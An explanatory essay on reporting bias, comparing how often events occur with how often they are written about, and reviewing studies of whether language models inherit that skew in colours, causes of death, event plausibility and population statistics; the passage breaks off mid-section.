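# Selective Publication and Language Models' Picture of Ordinary Human Life

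## How writing about life differs from life

A large language model is a computer program that learns from a very large collection of text to predict which words come next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models, and people ask them about ordinary life, such as what a normal salary is, whether a marriage sounds healthy, or how likely a treatment is to work. Good answers depend on knowing what is common. Models learn this mostly from writing, but how often people write about an experience does not match how often it happens.

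A base rate is how common something is in a population. If one adult in a hundred has a condition, its base rate is 1%. Reporting bias is the gap between how often things happen and how often people write about them. Two computer scientists, Gordon and Van Durme, named it in their 2013 paper *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, while working on programs that collect general knowledge from text. One such program, Knext, extracted almost a million statements that a person may have eyes and fewer than 1,600 that a person may have a spleen. In about a trillion words of web text from around 2006, "murdered" appeared 2.8 million times and "breathed" 725,000 times. The phrase "were late" appeared fifteen times as often as "were on time".

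To show that selective writing caused an error in a language model, a researcher needs to measure how often something occurs in the text, how often it occurs in the real population, and what the model answers. Comparing the text with the population reveals reporting bias, but not how that bias affected the model. Comparing the model's answers with the population can reveal an error, but something other than selective writing may have caused it.

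### From an event to a training set

Selection starts when a person decides what to mention. The philosopher Paul Grice held that speakers give as much information as the listener needs and no more, and Gordon and Van Durme build on this. People don't mention that a man has two legs, because the listener already assumes it, but they do mention it when he has one. Speakers also favour what interests people, whether or not it is surprising. A report on a forest fire will give the number of homes lost but won't mention the chipmunks. Rarity alone is not enough, because a scratch on the left biceps is unusual and almost nobody writes about one. Success interests people a good deal, and "won the race" occurs more than six times as often in the web text as "lost the race", although most races have at least as many losers as winners.

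Editors then choose what to publish from the things people have written or could write. Casolino (2020), in *Large scale analysis of violent death count in daily newspapers*, searched 42 million archive records of the New York Times and three Italian dailies for reports of killings and suicides. Foreign incidents with few deaths got fewer articles than the general pattern predicts, and the shortfall grew with distance from the newspaper's own country. Casolino also estimates that about 75% of domestic deaths and suicides went unreported under wartime and Fascist censorship. Scientific journals also select what they publish, and tend to publish positive or striking results more often than null ones, which is known as publication bias.

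On forums and social media, readers do much of the selecting. A vote puts a post in front of more people, some of whom vote for it too, and an account of an uneventful week rarely starts that process. Other sites then quote, syndicate and summarise the stories that spread, so a single event can produce thousands of references. Gordon and Van Durme suggested counting only distinct references, which would remove some of this repetition.

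Finally, developers decide what enters the training data. OpenAI trained GPT-2, its 2019 model, on web pages linked in Reddit posts with a score of at least three, so Reddit users' votes directly determined which pages were included. Developers commonly delete duplicate pages, which undoes part of the copying. They also filter for quality, and a filter that favours polished prose may drop some of the plain, clumsy writing in which people describe ordinary days. Most payslips, medical records and private messages never reach the open web.

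### The arithmetic of over-reporting

A simple model puts these stages together. Call the selection weight the number of times more often people write about one kind of event than another, per occurrence. An event's share of the text is then its real frequency times its selection weight, divided by the same product summed over all the kinds of event in question:

share of text for event *i* = (*p*ᵢ × *w*ᵢ) / (*p*₁*w*₁ + *p*₂*w*₂ + … + *p*ₙ*w*ₙ)

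Here *p* is the real frequency and *w* the selection weight. The division makes the shares add up to 100%.

Suppose something is true of 1% of people, and writers mention each of those people 50 times as often as each of the others. In a population of 10,000, if the other 9,900 people get one mention each, the 100 rare cases get 5,000. The rare cases then make up 5,000 of 14,900 mentions, or about 34%. A reader who assumed that people were mentioned equally often would overestimate the base rate by a factor of about 34.

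Weights multiply from stage to stage, so a weight of 50 can come from much smaller ones. If people are five times as likely to write a case down, editors are five times as likely to publish the result, and other sites copy it twice as often, the combined weight is 50. With a weight of 10, the same 1% would fill about 9% of mentions, and with a weight of 99 it would fill half.

Someone who knows the weight can run the calculation backwards and recover the 1%. But hardly anyone knows the weight, and it varies by genre, for example between sports pages and encyclopedias. The model also counts all mentions equally, though a reader learns more from a long memoir than from a passing reference.

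### Deaths in newspapers and films

Causes of death are well suited to measuring selection weights because governments count deaths carefully and the media mention them constantly. Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) compares American deaths in 2023 with that year's articles in the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Fox News website, for 15 causes that cover 76% of all deaths. Heart disease and cancer accounted for 56% of deaths from those causes and 7% of the coverage. Homicide and terrorism accounted for more than half of the coverage. In the New York Times, homicide's share of coverage was 43 times its share of deaths, and terrorism's share of coverage was over 18,000 times its share of deaths.

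The three outlets differ in politics, but their coverage of causes of death was very similar. The methods note for the comparison, *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (Acisu, 2025), reports similar results from more than 200 American outlets. It also gives reasons to treat the largest figures with caution. The search for terrorism picked up articles about conflicts abroad, while the death count covers only the 16 people whom terrorists killed in the United States that year. The search terms for homicide included "assault" and "shooting", which also appear in stories where nobody died. The very low share for heart disease is harder to attribute to the search method, because that search also included articles on high blood pressure.

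Isch's *Death in the news* examined a longer period, 1999 to 2020. Its dataset held 823,406 articles on 14 risks, according to Annenberg School for Communication's *How News Coverage Distorts America's Leading Causes of Death*. There was one article for every 323 deaths from heart disease, one for every three homicides, and 36 for every death from terrorism. Changes in the number of deaths accounted for only about 2% of the changes in coverage.

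Researchers had documented this skew by 1978. *The perception of dramatic risks* (Pachur, 2024) quotes a study from that year by Lichtenstein and colleagues, in which homicide was 23% less frequent than suicide, yet newspapers reported it 9.6 times as often. Our World in Data attributes much of the skew to novelty and reader demand. Nearly 2,000 Americans die of heart disease every day, so the headline would be the same each day, and readers click on stories about murder instead.

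Films differ from life even more in some respects. Beauregard, Danforth and Dodds (2024), in *Hollywood's misrepresentation of death*, sorted about 60,000 film deaths from a fan-written database by cause and compared them with American mortality in 2021. Heart disease caused 1% of film deaths and 19.6% of real ones, while suicide caused 3.9% of film deaths and 1.4% of real ones. According to the abstract, films also over-represent accidents, but in the paper's own figures accidents caused 2.1% of film deaths and 6.4% of real ones. Everything outside the leading causes, including murder, was counted as "other", which made up 92.4% of film deaths and 24.9% of real ones. The comparison therefore cannot show how over-represented murder is. The films also come from many countries and decades, while the mortality figures come from one country in one pandemic year.

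Dividing one event's mentions per case by another's turns such counts into selection weights. Gordon and Van Durme also give figures for crashes in the United States in 2006, when 4.3 million car crashes had 1.7 million mentions in the web text and 83 plane crashes had 604,000.

| Event | Compared with | Counts from | Implied selection weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Motorcycle crash | Car crash | Gordon and Van Durme | about 7 |
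| Homicide | Suicide | 1978 newspapers, in Pachur | about 12 |
| Suicide in films | Heart disease in films | Beauregard and colleagues | about 53 |
| Homicide | Heart disease | Isch | about 100 |
| Homicide | Heart disease | New York Times, in Our World in Data | about 450 |
| Terrorism death | Heart disease | Isch | about 12,000 |
| Plane crash | Car crash | Gordon and Van Durme | about 18,000 |

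These estimates are rough. The plane-crash figure is the number of web mentions of crashes anywhere, in any year, divided by the number of crashes in one country in one year. The two homicide estimates differ by a factor of more than four, and they use different years, outlets and search rules. Still, the 50 in the worked example is toward the low end of the list. Every row compares media with mortality or accident statistics, and none involves a language model.

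### What parents mention to children

Parents' conversation with their children also tilts toward the unusual, though parents have much less reason to dramatize than newspapers and filmmakers do. In *Children hear more about what is atypical than what is typical*, Bergey, Morris and Yurovsky (2020) used home recordings of 64 children in the Chicago area, made every four months from age 14 to 58 months. They extracted 1,901 adjective-noun pairs from 641,402 utterances by parents and asked online raters how common each combination is, from 1 ("never") to 7 ("always"). "Wooden shoe" scored 2.25, "red onion" 3.75 and "dirty garbage" 6.5.

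The pairs averaged about 0.8 points below the scale's midpoint, labeled "about half the time", when weighted by how often parents used them. Parents mostly mentioned features that the things they were describing usually lack. They did so somewhat less with the youngest children, who have the most to learn about what is normal, but even at 14 months the average was half a point below the midpoint. The children's own speech showed the same tendency. A larger follow-up, *Language selectively encodes atypical features of the world*, covers nearly 5,000 pairs and reports the same tendency among adults talking to each other.

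This comparison uses raters' opinions rather than counts of real shoes and onions, so it compares speech with what people believe to be typical. One would also expect the effect to be strongest for adjectives. A parent who says "carrot" without adding "orange" leaves out information that a child who has seen carrots doesn't need, but that a learner with only the words does.

### Why a model need not copy the skew

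A program that only counted adjectives might conclude that carrots are purple, and simple learners do make this kind of mistake. Bergey and colleagues trained word2vec, an older program that represents each word by the words that appear near it, on the parents' speech. Its scores had almost no correlation with the raters' judgements (0.03), while a version trained on Wikipedia reached 0.25. Of the two later models added in the follow-up, Google's BERT also did poorly, but OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, succeeded. So we can't tell from a skew in the text alone what a model will get wrong.

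A language model can learn a less skewed picture of life than stories give, partly because text also contains statistics. The Our World in Data article reports that heart disease accounts for 29% of deaths but 2.8% of New York Times coverage, so a model trained on that page gets both the skew and the correction. Census tables, medical reviews and encyclopedia entries provide similar corrections for incomes, marriages and illnesses. Stories far outnumber these pages, but a model can learn which kind of text is relevant to a given question instead of averaging them all together.

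Writing also contains indirect evidence of what people leave unsaid. Gordon and Van Durme list constructions that reveal what is normal. "Both my legs hurt" presupposes two legs. "I hadn't slept in days" implies that people usually sleep daily, and "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses often do. *Remarkable Features* (2023), a University of Chicago dissertation, reports that listeners also infer that a feature is probably unusual when someone mentions it, though the evidence for children of five and six is preliminary. A learner that makes the same inference can take "purple carrot" as a hint that carrots are usually some other colour.

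In theory, prediction alone could teach some of this. People rarely write "I have two cats. I have a cat.", because the first sentence already implies the second. *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (2022) proves that if writers always avoid such redundancy, a perfect model of their text must implicitly encode which sentences imply which others. Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested this on real models, from GPT-2 to Llama 2, in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* Sentence probabilities did predict whether one sentence implied another, well above chance, but on the broad test sets the relationship was the reverse of the one in the theory, because sentences implied by the previous one were more likely than the theory allows.

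The study's preferred explanation is that people repeat themselves. In ordinary documents, at least one sentence in a thousand or so only restated something its context already implied. If writers were strictly economical, the rate would be about one in 100,000. This repetition should help a model learn obvious facts, because writers state them more often than Grice's principle suggests. But learning that having two cats implies having one is very different from learning how many households have cats, and the study did not test the latter.

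*Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026), by contrast, argues that for models that learn from captioned images, more data does not make up for what captions omit. Colours are the easy case, because a model can learn "black" from shoes and apply it to horses. It cannot do the same with "before a game" and "before an exam", because the two look nothing alike, and such temporal wording appears in only about 0.2% of the data. Even for colours, the source matters. Zhang, Van Durme and colleagues (2022) found in *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* that, going by Wikipedia's wording, the typical penguin is blue.

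Encouragingly, human readers may not pick up the media's bias towards dramatic causes of death. Pachur reanalysed three datasets, from the United States, Germany and Switzerland, that recorded both media coverage and people's estimates of how many die from each cause. The media over-represented dramatic causes in all three. People's estimates showed the same bias only in the American data from 1978, and the three datasets together favoured no bias at all. The number of cases people could recall among their own family, friends and acquaintances did predict their estimates. (The Swiss data measured media coverage by what participants remembered, which makes that comparison weaker.) A language model has no acquaintances whose lives it can compare with media coverage. It does have statistics and the traces in text of what people leave unsaid, but whether it uses them depends partly on what happens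 after it has learned from the text.

### From training text to an answer

Training on text rewards a model for matching how often each continuation follows a given context in writing, not how often the events described happen in the world. Those frequencies depend on the context. Text that begins "The leading cause of death in the United States is" mostly continues with heart disease, but text that begins "The detective knelt beside the body and saw that he had died of" mostly does not. A model can be right about both texts and so contain, in effect, two incompatible pictures of how people die.

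In preference training, the next stage, developers have people compare pairs of answers, or use a second model to predict people's ratings, and adjust the language model toward the answers that score higher. In the standard mathematical treatment, training ideally multiplies each answer's original probability by *e*^(*r*/β), then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. Here *r* is the answer's rating and β sets how closely the model must stay to its original probabilities.

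This has the same form as the formula for mentions, with raters' approval as the selection weight. Raters who check figures will push a model toward true base rates. In the worked example, a factor of 1/50 on the over-reported answer would bring it from 34% back to 1%. Raters who prefer pleasant, polished or flattering answers will add a skew of their own, much as people's preference for attractive faces can shape which pictures an image generator produces.

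A language model assigns a probability to each possible continuation, and the software then draws one, a step called sampling. A setting called temperature controls the draw. At 1 the software uses the probabilities as they are, lower values favour the likeliest option, and at 0 the software always picks it. Suppose a model gives the over-reported event in the example 34% and the ordinary alternative 66%, each as a single word. The event then comes up about 20% of the time at a temperature of 0.5, and never at 0. If the model had given the event 60%, it would come up 69% of the time at 0.5, and always at 0. Low temperatures therefore shrink the spread, meaning how much people in a population differ from one another. They can also hide an over-reported event if its probability starts below one half, or exaggerate it if the probability starts above.

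Elicitation is how a researcher draws out a model's belief, and the method matters because the same model can give different answers to what looks like the same question. The most direct method is to ask for a percentage, such as the share of American deaths caused by heart disease. A model may answer well by recalling a published figure, even if that figure doesn't influence anything else it writes. Another method is to ask an open question many times, such as "Name something an American might die of", and count the answers. The count depends on the sampling settings and on how the model interprets the question, since "might" can be read as a request for variety.

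The third form is to have the model invent people. A researcher asks for a thousand short biographies and tallies the causes of death in them. Each biography describes a persona, a fictional person that a model invents or that a user tells it to speak as. Inventing a persona is a kind of fiction writing, so the model follows the frequencies found in films and novels. A model could state heart disease's share of deaths exactly and still have most of its characters die in car crashes.

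## Rare events and typical colours: the first tests

The programs that Gordon and Van Durme studied counted how often claims appeared in text and treated the most frequent as the most reliable. This sometimes works. Knext found 327 instances of the claim that the Earth may revolve around the Sun, and 126 of the reverse. But the web text mentions someone's head 18.9 million times and someone's gallbladder 17,419 times, so by the same rule, heads would be about a thousand times as common as gallbladders. Murder would also be more than four times as common as hugging.

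More text would not obviously help, because people leave out the obvious however much they write. When human judges rated Knext's claims, they preferred those found at least twice to those found once, but further repetition made no difference. Some knowledge may never appear in writing. People learn that an object can't be in two places at once before they can talk, and have no reason to mention it afterwards. Cyc, a large hand-built collection of common knowledge, once inferred that everyone born before 1900 was famous, because the only people from that period it included were famous.

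Still, Gordon and Van Durme wrote only that reporting bias might, at worst, limit how much anyone can learn from text, and they invited others to show that it wasn't a real problem. Even their best-known example depends on the counting method. Murder appears more often than breathing in the raw web text, but Knext counted breathing more often, by 41,215 to 16,890, partly because it discarded claims about murder that lacked a victim.

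### From counting to prediction

Seven years later, Shwartz and Choi (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, repeated the exercise on the language models BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, a version of BERT trained on much more web text. Unusually, they compared real frequencies with both text and models.

Shwartz and Choi listed things that people do or undergo, from many times a day to almost never, and estimated the real frequencies from published American figures. At 23,040 breaths a day and a life expectancy of 78.54 years, a person breathes about 660 million times in a lifetime. One death in 229 is a murder, so the average person is murdered about 0.004 times. To estimate how often text mentions each event, they counted how often each verb follows "person is" in Google's collection of web phrases. They also used BERT and RoBERTa to fill the gap in sentences such as "The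 person is ___", and GPT-2 to predict the next word. They then scaled each set of figures to add up to 100%.

| Action | Times per life | Share in text | BERT | RoBERTa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thinking | 1.4 billion | 9.2% | 17.4% | 0.9% |
| Breathing | 660 million | 0.35% | 2.0% | 0.8% |
| Eating | 86,000 | 1.2% | 2.6% | 1.1% |
| Getting married | 1.7 | 0.5% | 5.4% | 22.6% |
| Dying | 1 | 15.5% | 3.7% | 16.6% |
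| Being murdered | 0.004 | 3.0% | 5.2% | 7.9% |

Shwartz and Choi concluded that the models fill in some of what writers leave unsaid but overestimate very rare events, even more than the text does. Breathing illustrates the first half, since both models in the table gave it a larger share than the text did. For the second half, RoBERTa scored all eight of the rarest actions above their share of the text, and BERT scored five of the eight above it. BERT's likeliest words after "The person" were "wins", "died", "dies" and "won". (GPT-2's scores for the actions in the published list add up to only about 4%, which makes them hard to compare with the rest.)

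The evidence that models amplify reporting bias is weaker than later papers imply when they cite this study as proof. On the study's overall measure of distance from reality, where zero is a perfect match, the text scored 2.94, RoBERTa 3.08, and BERT and GPT-2 3.77. Yet in the detailed figures, BERT is closer to reality than the text on thinking, breathing and blinking, which make up most of the real total. The discussion also cites BERT as a model that overestimates dying, but BERT's figure for dying is far below the text's. The count for murder includes the word "killed", which also covers accidents and wars. Subtracting the separate figure for "killed" leaves about 0.4% in the text, 0.6% in BERT and 4.6% in RoBERTa, so most of the exaggeration is RoBERTa's. The text figures also come from Google's phrases, which are only a stand-in for the text each model learned from.

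Reading these scores as beliefs is also problematic, and Shwartz and Choi say that the scores are not frequencies. People mostly write "the person is breathing" when there is some doubt, so a low score for "breathing" may only reflect how people write.

The study also tested the models' predictions of what would happen next. After "The man turned on the faucet", the largest GPT-2 produced a man's blood spraying everywhere under one setting and water flowing in a bathtub under another. The same model chose the likelier of two causes or outcomes 61% of the time, compared with 55% for the simplest baseline. Gordon and Van Durme had hoped that phrases like "but it didn't break" would reveal what normally happens. Adding such phrases usually lowered the models' scores, because the models connected onions with watering eyes, for example, but handled "not" badly.

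### The colour of a banana

Shwartz and Choi tested colours too, but they took the right answers from Wikipedia's wording, which has the same bias. Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021), in *The World of an Octopus*, instead had crowdworkers rate how often each of 521 everyday objects comes in each of 11 colours. Every batch included spinach, and the researchers rejected workers who didn't rate it more than half green. Of the objects, 198 have one typical colour (carrots, for example), 208 have a few (apples) and 115 can be almost any colour (shirts).

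In Google Books, "green banana" is more than four times as common as "yellow banana". Writers gave a colour for 5.6% of mentions of objects with one typical colour and 20.3% of mentions of objects that can be any colour, as we would expect if they leave out the obvious.

Paik and colleagues then tested 14 versions of GPT-2, RoBERTa and ALBERT (another relative of BERT) with sentences such as "Most bananas are ___". The models' colours correlated at about 0.63 with the colours in Google Books, but only at 0.40 to 0.43 with people's ratings. The best version of RoBERTa named the typical colour of 42.9% of one-colour objects, slightly below the 43.9% achieved by picking the colour that appears most often beside the object's name in Google Books.

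This is better evidence that selective writing caused an error, because the study measured the text, the models and human judgements for the same objects, and the models resembled the text more than the human judgements. However, Google Books is again a stand-in for the training text, and the human reference is people's judgement of the objects' colours rather than a count of real objects. The models were also only slightly worse than the text, by about 5% for one-colour objects, and no worse for any-colour objects. Paik and colleagues nevertheless concluded that text alone inherently limits what a model can learn, and recommended training on images as well.

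A year later, much larger models did far better. In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) tested models on the same 521 objects. The largest had 540 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), compared with 1.5 billion for the largest model in the earlier colour study. (The octopus in both titles comes from a thought experiment about an animal that learns language from messages between people on land, without ever seeing it.) The table gives results for GPT-3 and for Google's PaLM after five worked examples.

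| Source of the answer | Parameters | Correct, all objects | Correct, one-colour objects | Correlation with people | Correlation with text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Counts in Google Books | – | 36.3% | 43.9% | 0.44 | 1.00 |
| GPT-3, smallest | 350 million | 20.5% | 19.7% | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| GPT-3, largest | 175 billion | 63.1% | 82.3% | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| PaLM, smallest | 8 billion | 43.8% | 53.0% | 0.53 | 0.62 |
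| PaLM, middle | 62 billion | 58.2% | 73.2% | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| PaLM, largest | 540 billion | 64.9% | 80.8% | 0.66 | 0.60 |

As GPT-3 grew, its answers first moved closer to the colours given in text, then slightly away from them, while agreement with people kept rising. The researchers examined ten errors by the largest PaLM model and found only one clear mistake, which was giving red as the colour of picnic baskets. Zhang and colleagues had found that size didn't help, but the models in the earlier studies mostly had a few hundred million parameters, too few for the improvement to show.

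Prompting mattered almost as much as model size. The largest PaLM got 80.8% of one-colour objects right with the five examples and 53.0% without them, so a test without examples would have underestimated what the model had learned from text.

Liu and colleagues don't know how the large models did it. The models may have learned from longer passages where the colour is never directly beside the noun, which are missed by counts of two- and three-word phrases. They may also have learned that "most", a word in the test question, goes with typical colours. *Large Language Models estimate fine-grained human color-concept associations* (2024), which compares GPT-4's ratings with people's, suggests that models may also learn from the colour codes that web pages contain alongside their ordinary text.

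### Why lives are harder than bananas

The colour test only checks whether a model ranks an object's typical colour first. A model that assigned bananas 40% yellow and 35% green would pass despite being badly wrong about how many bananas are green. For incomes or marriages, the proportions matter. A model that exactly copied the text's proportions for the event that happens to 1% of people but fills 34% of the text would still correctly rank not experiencing it as more likely, so a test like the colour test would find no error.

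The results already show signs of this difference. On one-colour objects the largest PaLM was right about the top colour 80.8% of the time, but its ranking of all 11 colours correlated with people's at only 0.63. Some of that shortfall means little, because the measure also counts the order of colours an object rarely has, such as pink and blue for carrots. But the overall score of 64.9% implies that PaLM was right only about 55% of the time on objects with several typical colours or none. People also agree less about those objects, which makes the test harder.

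Text also states the typical colour of bananas directly. Parents and picture books tell children that bananas are yellow, and one such sentence is enough because nearly all ripe bananas are. Only a statistic can describe how long marriages typically last, and it goes out of date and differs between countries. Indirect evidence about marriages is also weaker. The phrase "green banana" suggests that bananas are usually some other colour, but a reader can't infer from a story about a divorce whether 10% or 50% of marriages end that way.

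### Unlikely events and impossible ones

Experiments on everyday events come somewhat closer to human lives. Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues (2022), in *Event knowledge in large language models*, gave five models pairs of sentences and checked which sentence each model assigned the higher probability. When one event was impossible, as in "The laptop bought the teacher", the models favoured the possible one in 93% to 98% of pairs. When both events were possible but one was unlikely, as in "The boy tutored the nanny", they favoured the likelier one in only 74% to 84% of pairs. People's average ratings gave the expected answer in 100% of the pairs with an impossible event and 95% of the pairs with an unlikely one.

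Kauf and colleagues suggest reporting bias as one explanation. Writers describe unlikely events out of proportion to how often they happen but almost never describe impossible ones, so a model would learn to rule out impossible events but not unlikely ones. The researchers didn't test this explanation or count how often the events occur in text or in the world. Wording also clearly affected the models' scores. When the researchers replaced the words in a sentence with near-synonyms, people's ratings of the two versions had a correlation of 0.90, while the models' scores had correlations between 0.27 and 0.56.

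A follow-up points to word association as another cause. In *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025) tested 35 models, including versions of Llama 3 and Gemma 2, on pairs of sentences in which the impossible one fits the topic better than the possible one. For example, an explorer could give a car a parking ticket, though it would be odd, while a brake could not, but the word "brake" is closely associated with cars. No model did better than chance on these pairs, and many did worse. Over-reporting can hardly explain this result, since people don't write about brakes issuing parking tickets.

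### What size does and doesn't fix

Kauf and colleagues found that larger models were better at telling likely events from unlikely ones, although their largest, with 30 billion parameters, did worse than people. Michaelov and colleagues followed one family of models, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, through training. Accuracy generally improved on the easier comparisons, but it never rose above chance on the brake-and-explorer kind, where the larger models tended to get worse as training went on.

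*Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* tested models that learn from captioned images on four things captions tend to omit: position, number, negation and time. It evaluated 32 versions of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, across different model sizes and amounts of training. Larger models and more training did not improve performance on position or time, and improved it very little on negation. Counting improved, but reaching human accuracy would take several orders of magnitude more computation.

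The same study shows that a model needn't be huge to do well if its training data contain the missing information. Molmo, whose developers told caption writers to mention positions, reached 87.6% on position with about 7 billion parameters, while the CLIP models stayed near the 25% expected from guessing. OpenAI's o1 scored 97.6% on position and 97% on time, but only 64.7% on negation. OpenAI doesn't publish its training data, so outsiders can't tell how much of o1's performance came from size and how much from better captions.

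The newest models named in these studies date from 2024. Most of the text tests used models without preference training, so they measured what the models had learned from prediction alone, not how a chatbot would answer a person's question.

### Which people get a label

Reporting bias also affects how writers describe people. A caption writer may call one child "a little girl" and another "an Asian girl", treating the first as the default. *Introducing MARB* (Södahl Bladsjö and Muñoz Sánchez, 2025) looked for this habit in 20 billion words of online news. The word "Black" came before "woman" in 1.6% of cases and "white" in about 0.5%. The United States has roughly five white residents for every Black one, so if the news were all American, the implied selection weight would be about 16. Across all the racial groups studied, larger groups were mentioned more often (a rank correlation of 0.67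 with census figures), but not in proportion to their size.

To test models, the two researchers collected 28,500 sentences from the web that contain "a person", "a woman" or "a man". They added descriptors to copies of these sentences, changing "a woman" to "a trans woman", for example, and measured how much less predictable each sentence became. They tested racial descriptors on BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, and descriptors of sexuality and gender identity on Mistral, Llama and Gemma. Every descriptor made the sentences less predictable in every model. The effect was generally smaller for women than for men, especially with "Asian".

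"Black" and "white" were on average the two least surprising racial descriptors. If models had only learned that writers leave out the default, "white" should have been one of the more surprising. The researchers connect the result to American public debate, which often reduces race to those two groups. Adding a descriptor also makes each sentence longer, which by itself affects the measure. The test measures how predictable a word is to a model in a sentence, not the model's estimate of how many people belong to each group.

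## Answers compared with United States population surveys

Answering a question about illness or income often requires numbers. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (Plečko, Okanović and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tired 45-year-old woman, a non-smoker with a body mass index of 29, who asks a chatbot how likely she is to have diabetes. A good answer starts from how common diabetes is among women like her. National surveys measure many rates of this kind, and the researchers used ten American datasets to test whether models reproduce them accurately.

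### Ten datasets and two ways of asking

Four of the datasets are surveys of health, medical care and drug use. The others cover work, pay and education (the Census Bureau's American Community Survey), household wealth and debt, political views, university degrees, occupations and arrests. The researchers built 169 tasks from these datasets. In 75 of them, one characteristic defines each group, as in salary by age or marijuana use by race. The other 94 combine two to five characteristics, as in diabetes by age, sex and income, and always have a yes-or-no outcome.

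In one method, the researchers asked the model about a person, for example "Has a person aged 16 years ever used marijuana?", and listed the possible answers with a letter for each. They then recorded the probability the model gave each letter as its next word. If the letter for "yes" got 1% and the letter for "no" got 3%, with the rest going to other words, they counted this as a 25% probability of "yes". They repeated each question with the options in different orders and averaged the results, because models can favour an answer for its position in the list.

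The other method was to ask the model for a probability: "What is the probability that a person aged 16 years ever used marijuana?" The model could choose 0%, 100% or one of twenty intervals in between, each five percentage points wide. The researchers took the model's most likely choice and, if it was an interval, used the midpoint.

Nobody can know whether an unnamed 16-year-old has used marijuana, so a model asked this question may give its best single guess rather than a probability that matches the rate. If 20% of 16-year-olds had used the drug, the best guess would still be "no", and a model that put all its probability on "no" would appear to estimate the rate at zero. Low scores by this method therefore partly reflect how a model interprets the question.

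### The scoring formula

For each group, the researchers add up the differences between the model's probabilities and the real shares, ignoring whether each difference is positive or negative. They average these sums over the groups, giving larger groups more weight, and call the result the distance, *D*. They then compare it with the distance of an uninformed guess:

score = 100 × (1 − *D* of the model / *D* of the best uninformed guess), or 0 if this is negative

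For a yes-or-no question, the formula uses the more accurate of two uninformed guesses. One is 50% for every group. The other is 0% for every group if the outcome is true of at most half the population, and 100% otherwise. A model scores 100 if its answers are statistically indistinguishable from the survey's.

Suppose 20% of a group has done something and a model's answer is 35%. The answer is 15 points too high on "yes" and 15 too low on "no", so its distance is 0.30. Guessing 0% has a distance of 0.40 and guessing 50% has a distance of 0.60, so the best uninformed guess is 0%. The model's score is 100 × (1 − 0.30/0.40), or 25.

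The same formula is much stricter for some rates than for others. If the real share is 48%, a guess of 50% is only two points off, and a model must come closer than that to score above zero. This may be why eight of the 11 tasks that Plečko and colleagues list as zeros for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 concern marijuana, if about half the people in many groups have tried it. Rare outcomes cause a different problem. If something is true of 1% of people, a model that correctly chose "0%–5%" would still score zero, because its answer would count as 2.5%, which is further from 1% than 0% is.

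### Worse than one number for everybody

The main comparison covered open models (ones anyone can download) with 7 to 70 billion parameters, including versions of Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Phi-4. When the researchers asked the models about a person, the best model averaged 22 out of 100 on tasks with one characteristic and 17 on tasks with several. When they asked for a probability, the best averages were 41 and 33.

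Some of that improvement was very large for a change of wording. Plečko and colleagues list individual models' scores on the 94 harder tasks in an earlier version of the study, from May 2025. Phi-4 rose from 17 to 33, Gemma 3 from 13 to 33 and the larger Llama 3 from 7 to 27, although the smaller Llama 3 got worse. Each model's training was the same under both wordings, so the lower scores understate what these models had learned about the population.

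GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, two OpenAI models from 2025, did better than the open models on the 63 tasks the researchers gave them. But none of the models beat a simple baseline that gives every group the overall population average, so that a 20-year-old and an 80-year-old get the same risk of diabetes. This baseline scores 46.

This is the benchmark's most damaging result, though the comparison is a little unfair. The baseline starts with the exact national rate from the survey, while a model has to estimate it. A model could score worse than the baseline because it gets either the national rate or the differences between groups wrong, and the score doesn't separate the two errors.

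Models did best on arrests, census questions, degrees and occupations. For all of these except the census questions, the agencies publish the exact tables the researchers used, and the May 2025 version suggested that the tables were in the models' training data. The later version checked two models for signs that they had memorised the questions and found none. The tables could still have helped, because a model can learn from published statistics that most nurses are women without having seen the test question. The scoring may also favour these subjects. The share of women, for example, varies so much between occupations that no single guess fits them all, which makes the uninformed guess easy to beat.

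Statistical theory predicts that combinations of characteristics should be hard, since the amount of data needed grows exponentially with the number of characteristics. Models did score lower on combined tasks than on single ones, but Plečko and colleagues found no clear decline from two characteristics to five. They also compared models before and after the training that makes them follow instructions, which usually includes preference training. The later versions did as well or better on average in every family of models, so this training doesn't seem to cause their poor knowledge of the population. Caution about sensitive subjects doesn't explain much of it either, because most models did only slightly worse on the 118 tasks that mention sex or race. Web search and fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, chosen set of texts) brought little improvement.

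Plečko and colleagues also conclude that a model with the wrong rates is not guaranteed to be right about the effect of a change, such as whether losing weight would lower the tired woman's risk. They draw on a theorem about causal reasoning, which states that nobody can work out such an effect from assumptions about causes alone, without also knowing how often the relevant things occur together. The model could still be right, for instance because its training text included a trial that measured the effect of losing weight.

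### Too high or too low

In the worked example, a model that answered 5% would get the same 25 points as the model that answered 35%. A signed error, which keeps the direction of the mistake, would distinguish them (−15 points against +15). The benchmark's score discards the sign, and the discussion of the results doesn't restore it. The benchmark therefore can't show that models exaggerate success or drama.

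The comparison with surveys can't show that selective writing caused the models' errors, because Plečko and colleagues didn't measure how often people write about cocaine use or home ownership. Many of the errors may come from a lack of relevant training text, since hardly anyone writes about the rate of cocaine use among graduates of a given age and race.

Even signed errors would be hard to interpret for rare outcomes, because uncertainty and over-reporting both raise the estimate. A model that is unsure tends to give a middling answer, which is far too high for something true of 2% of people. A better test would use common outcomes that people rarely write about. Uncertainty would lower those estimates toward the middle, and under-reporting might lower them much further.

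### Invented residents of Colorado and Mississippi

Two of the signs missing from the benchmark appear in a smaller study. In *Using Zero-Shot LLM-Generated Survey Data for Geographically Explicit Population Synthesis*, Anderson, Von Hoene and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to invent respondents to a 2023 government health survey. Each model produced 6,220 residents of Colorado and 3,044 of Mississippi, in batches of 75, with answers to 14 questions. The researchers asked for realistic proportions but supplied no figures.

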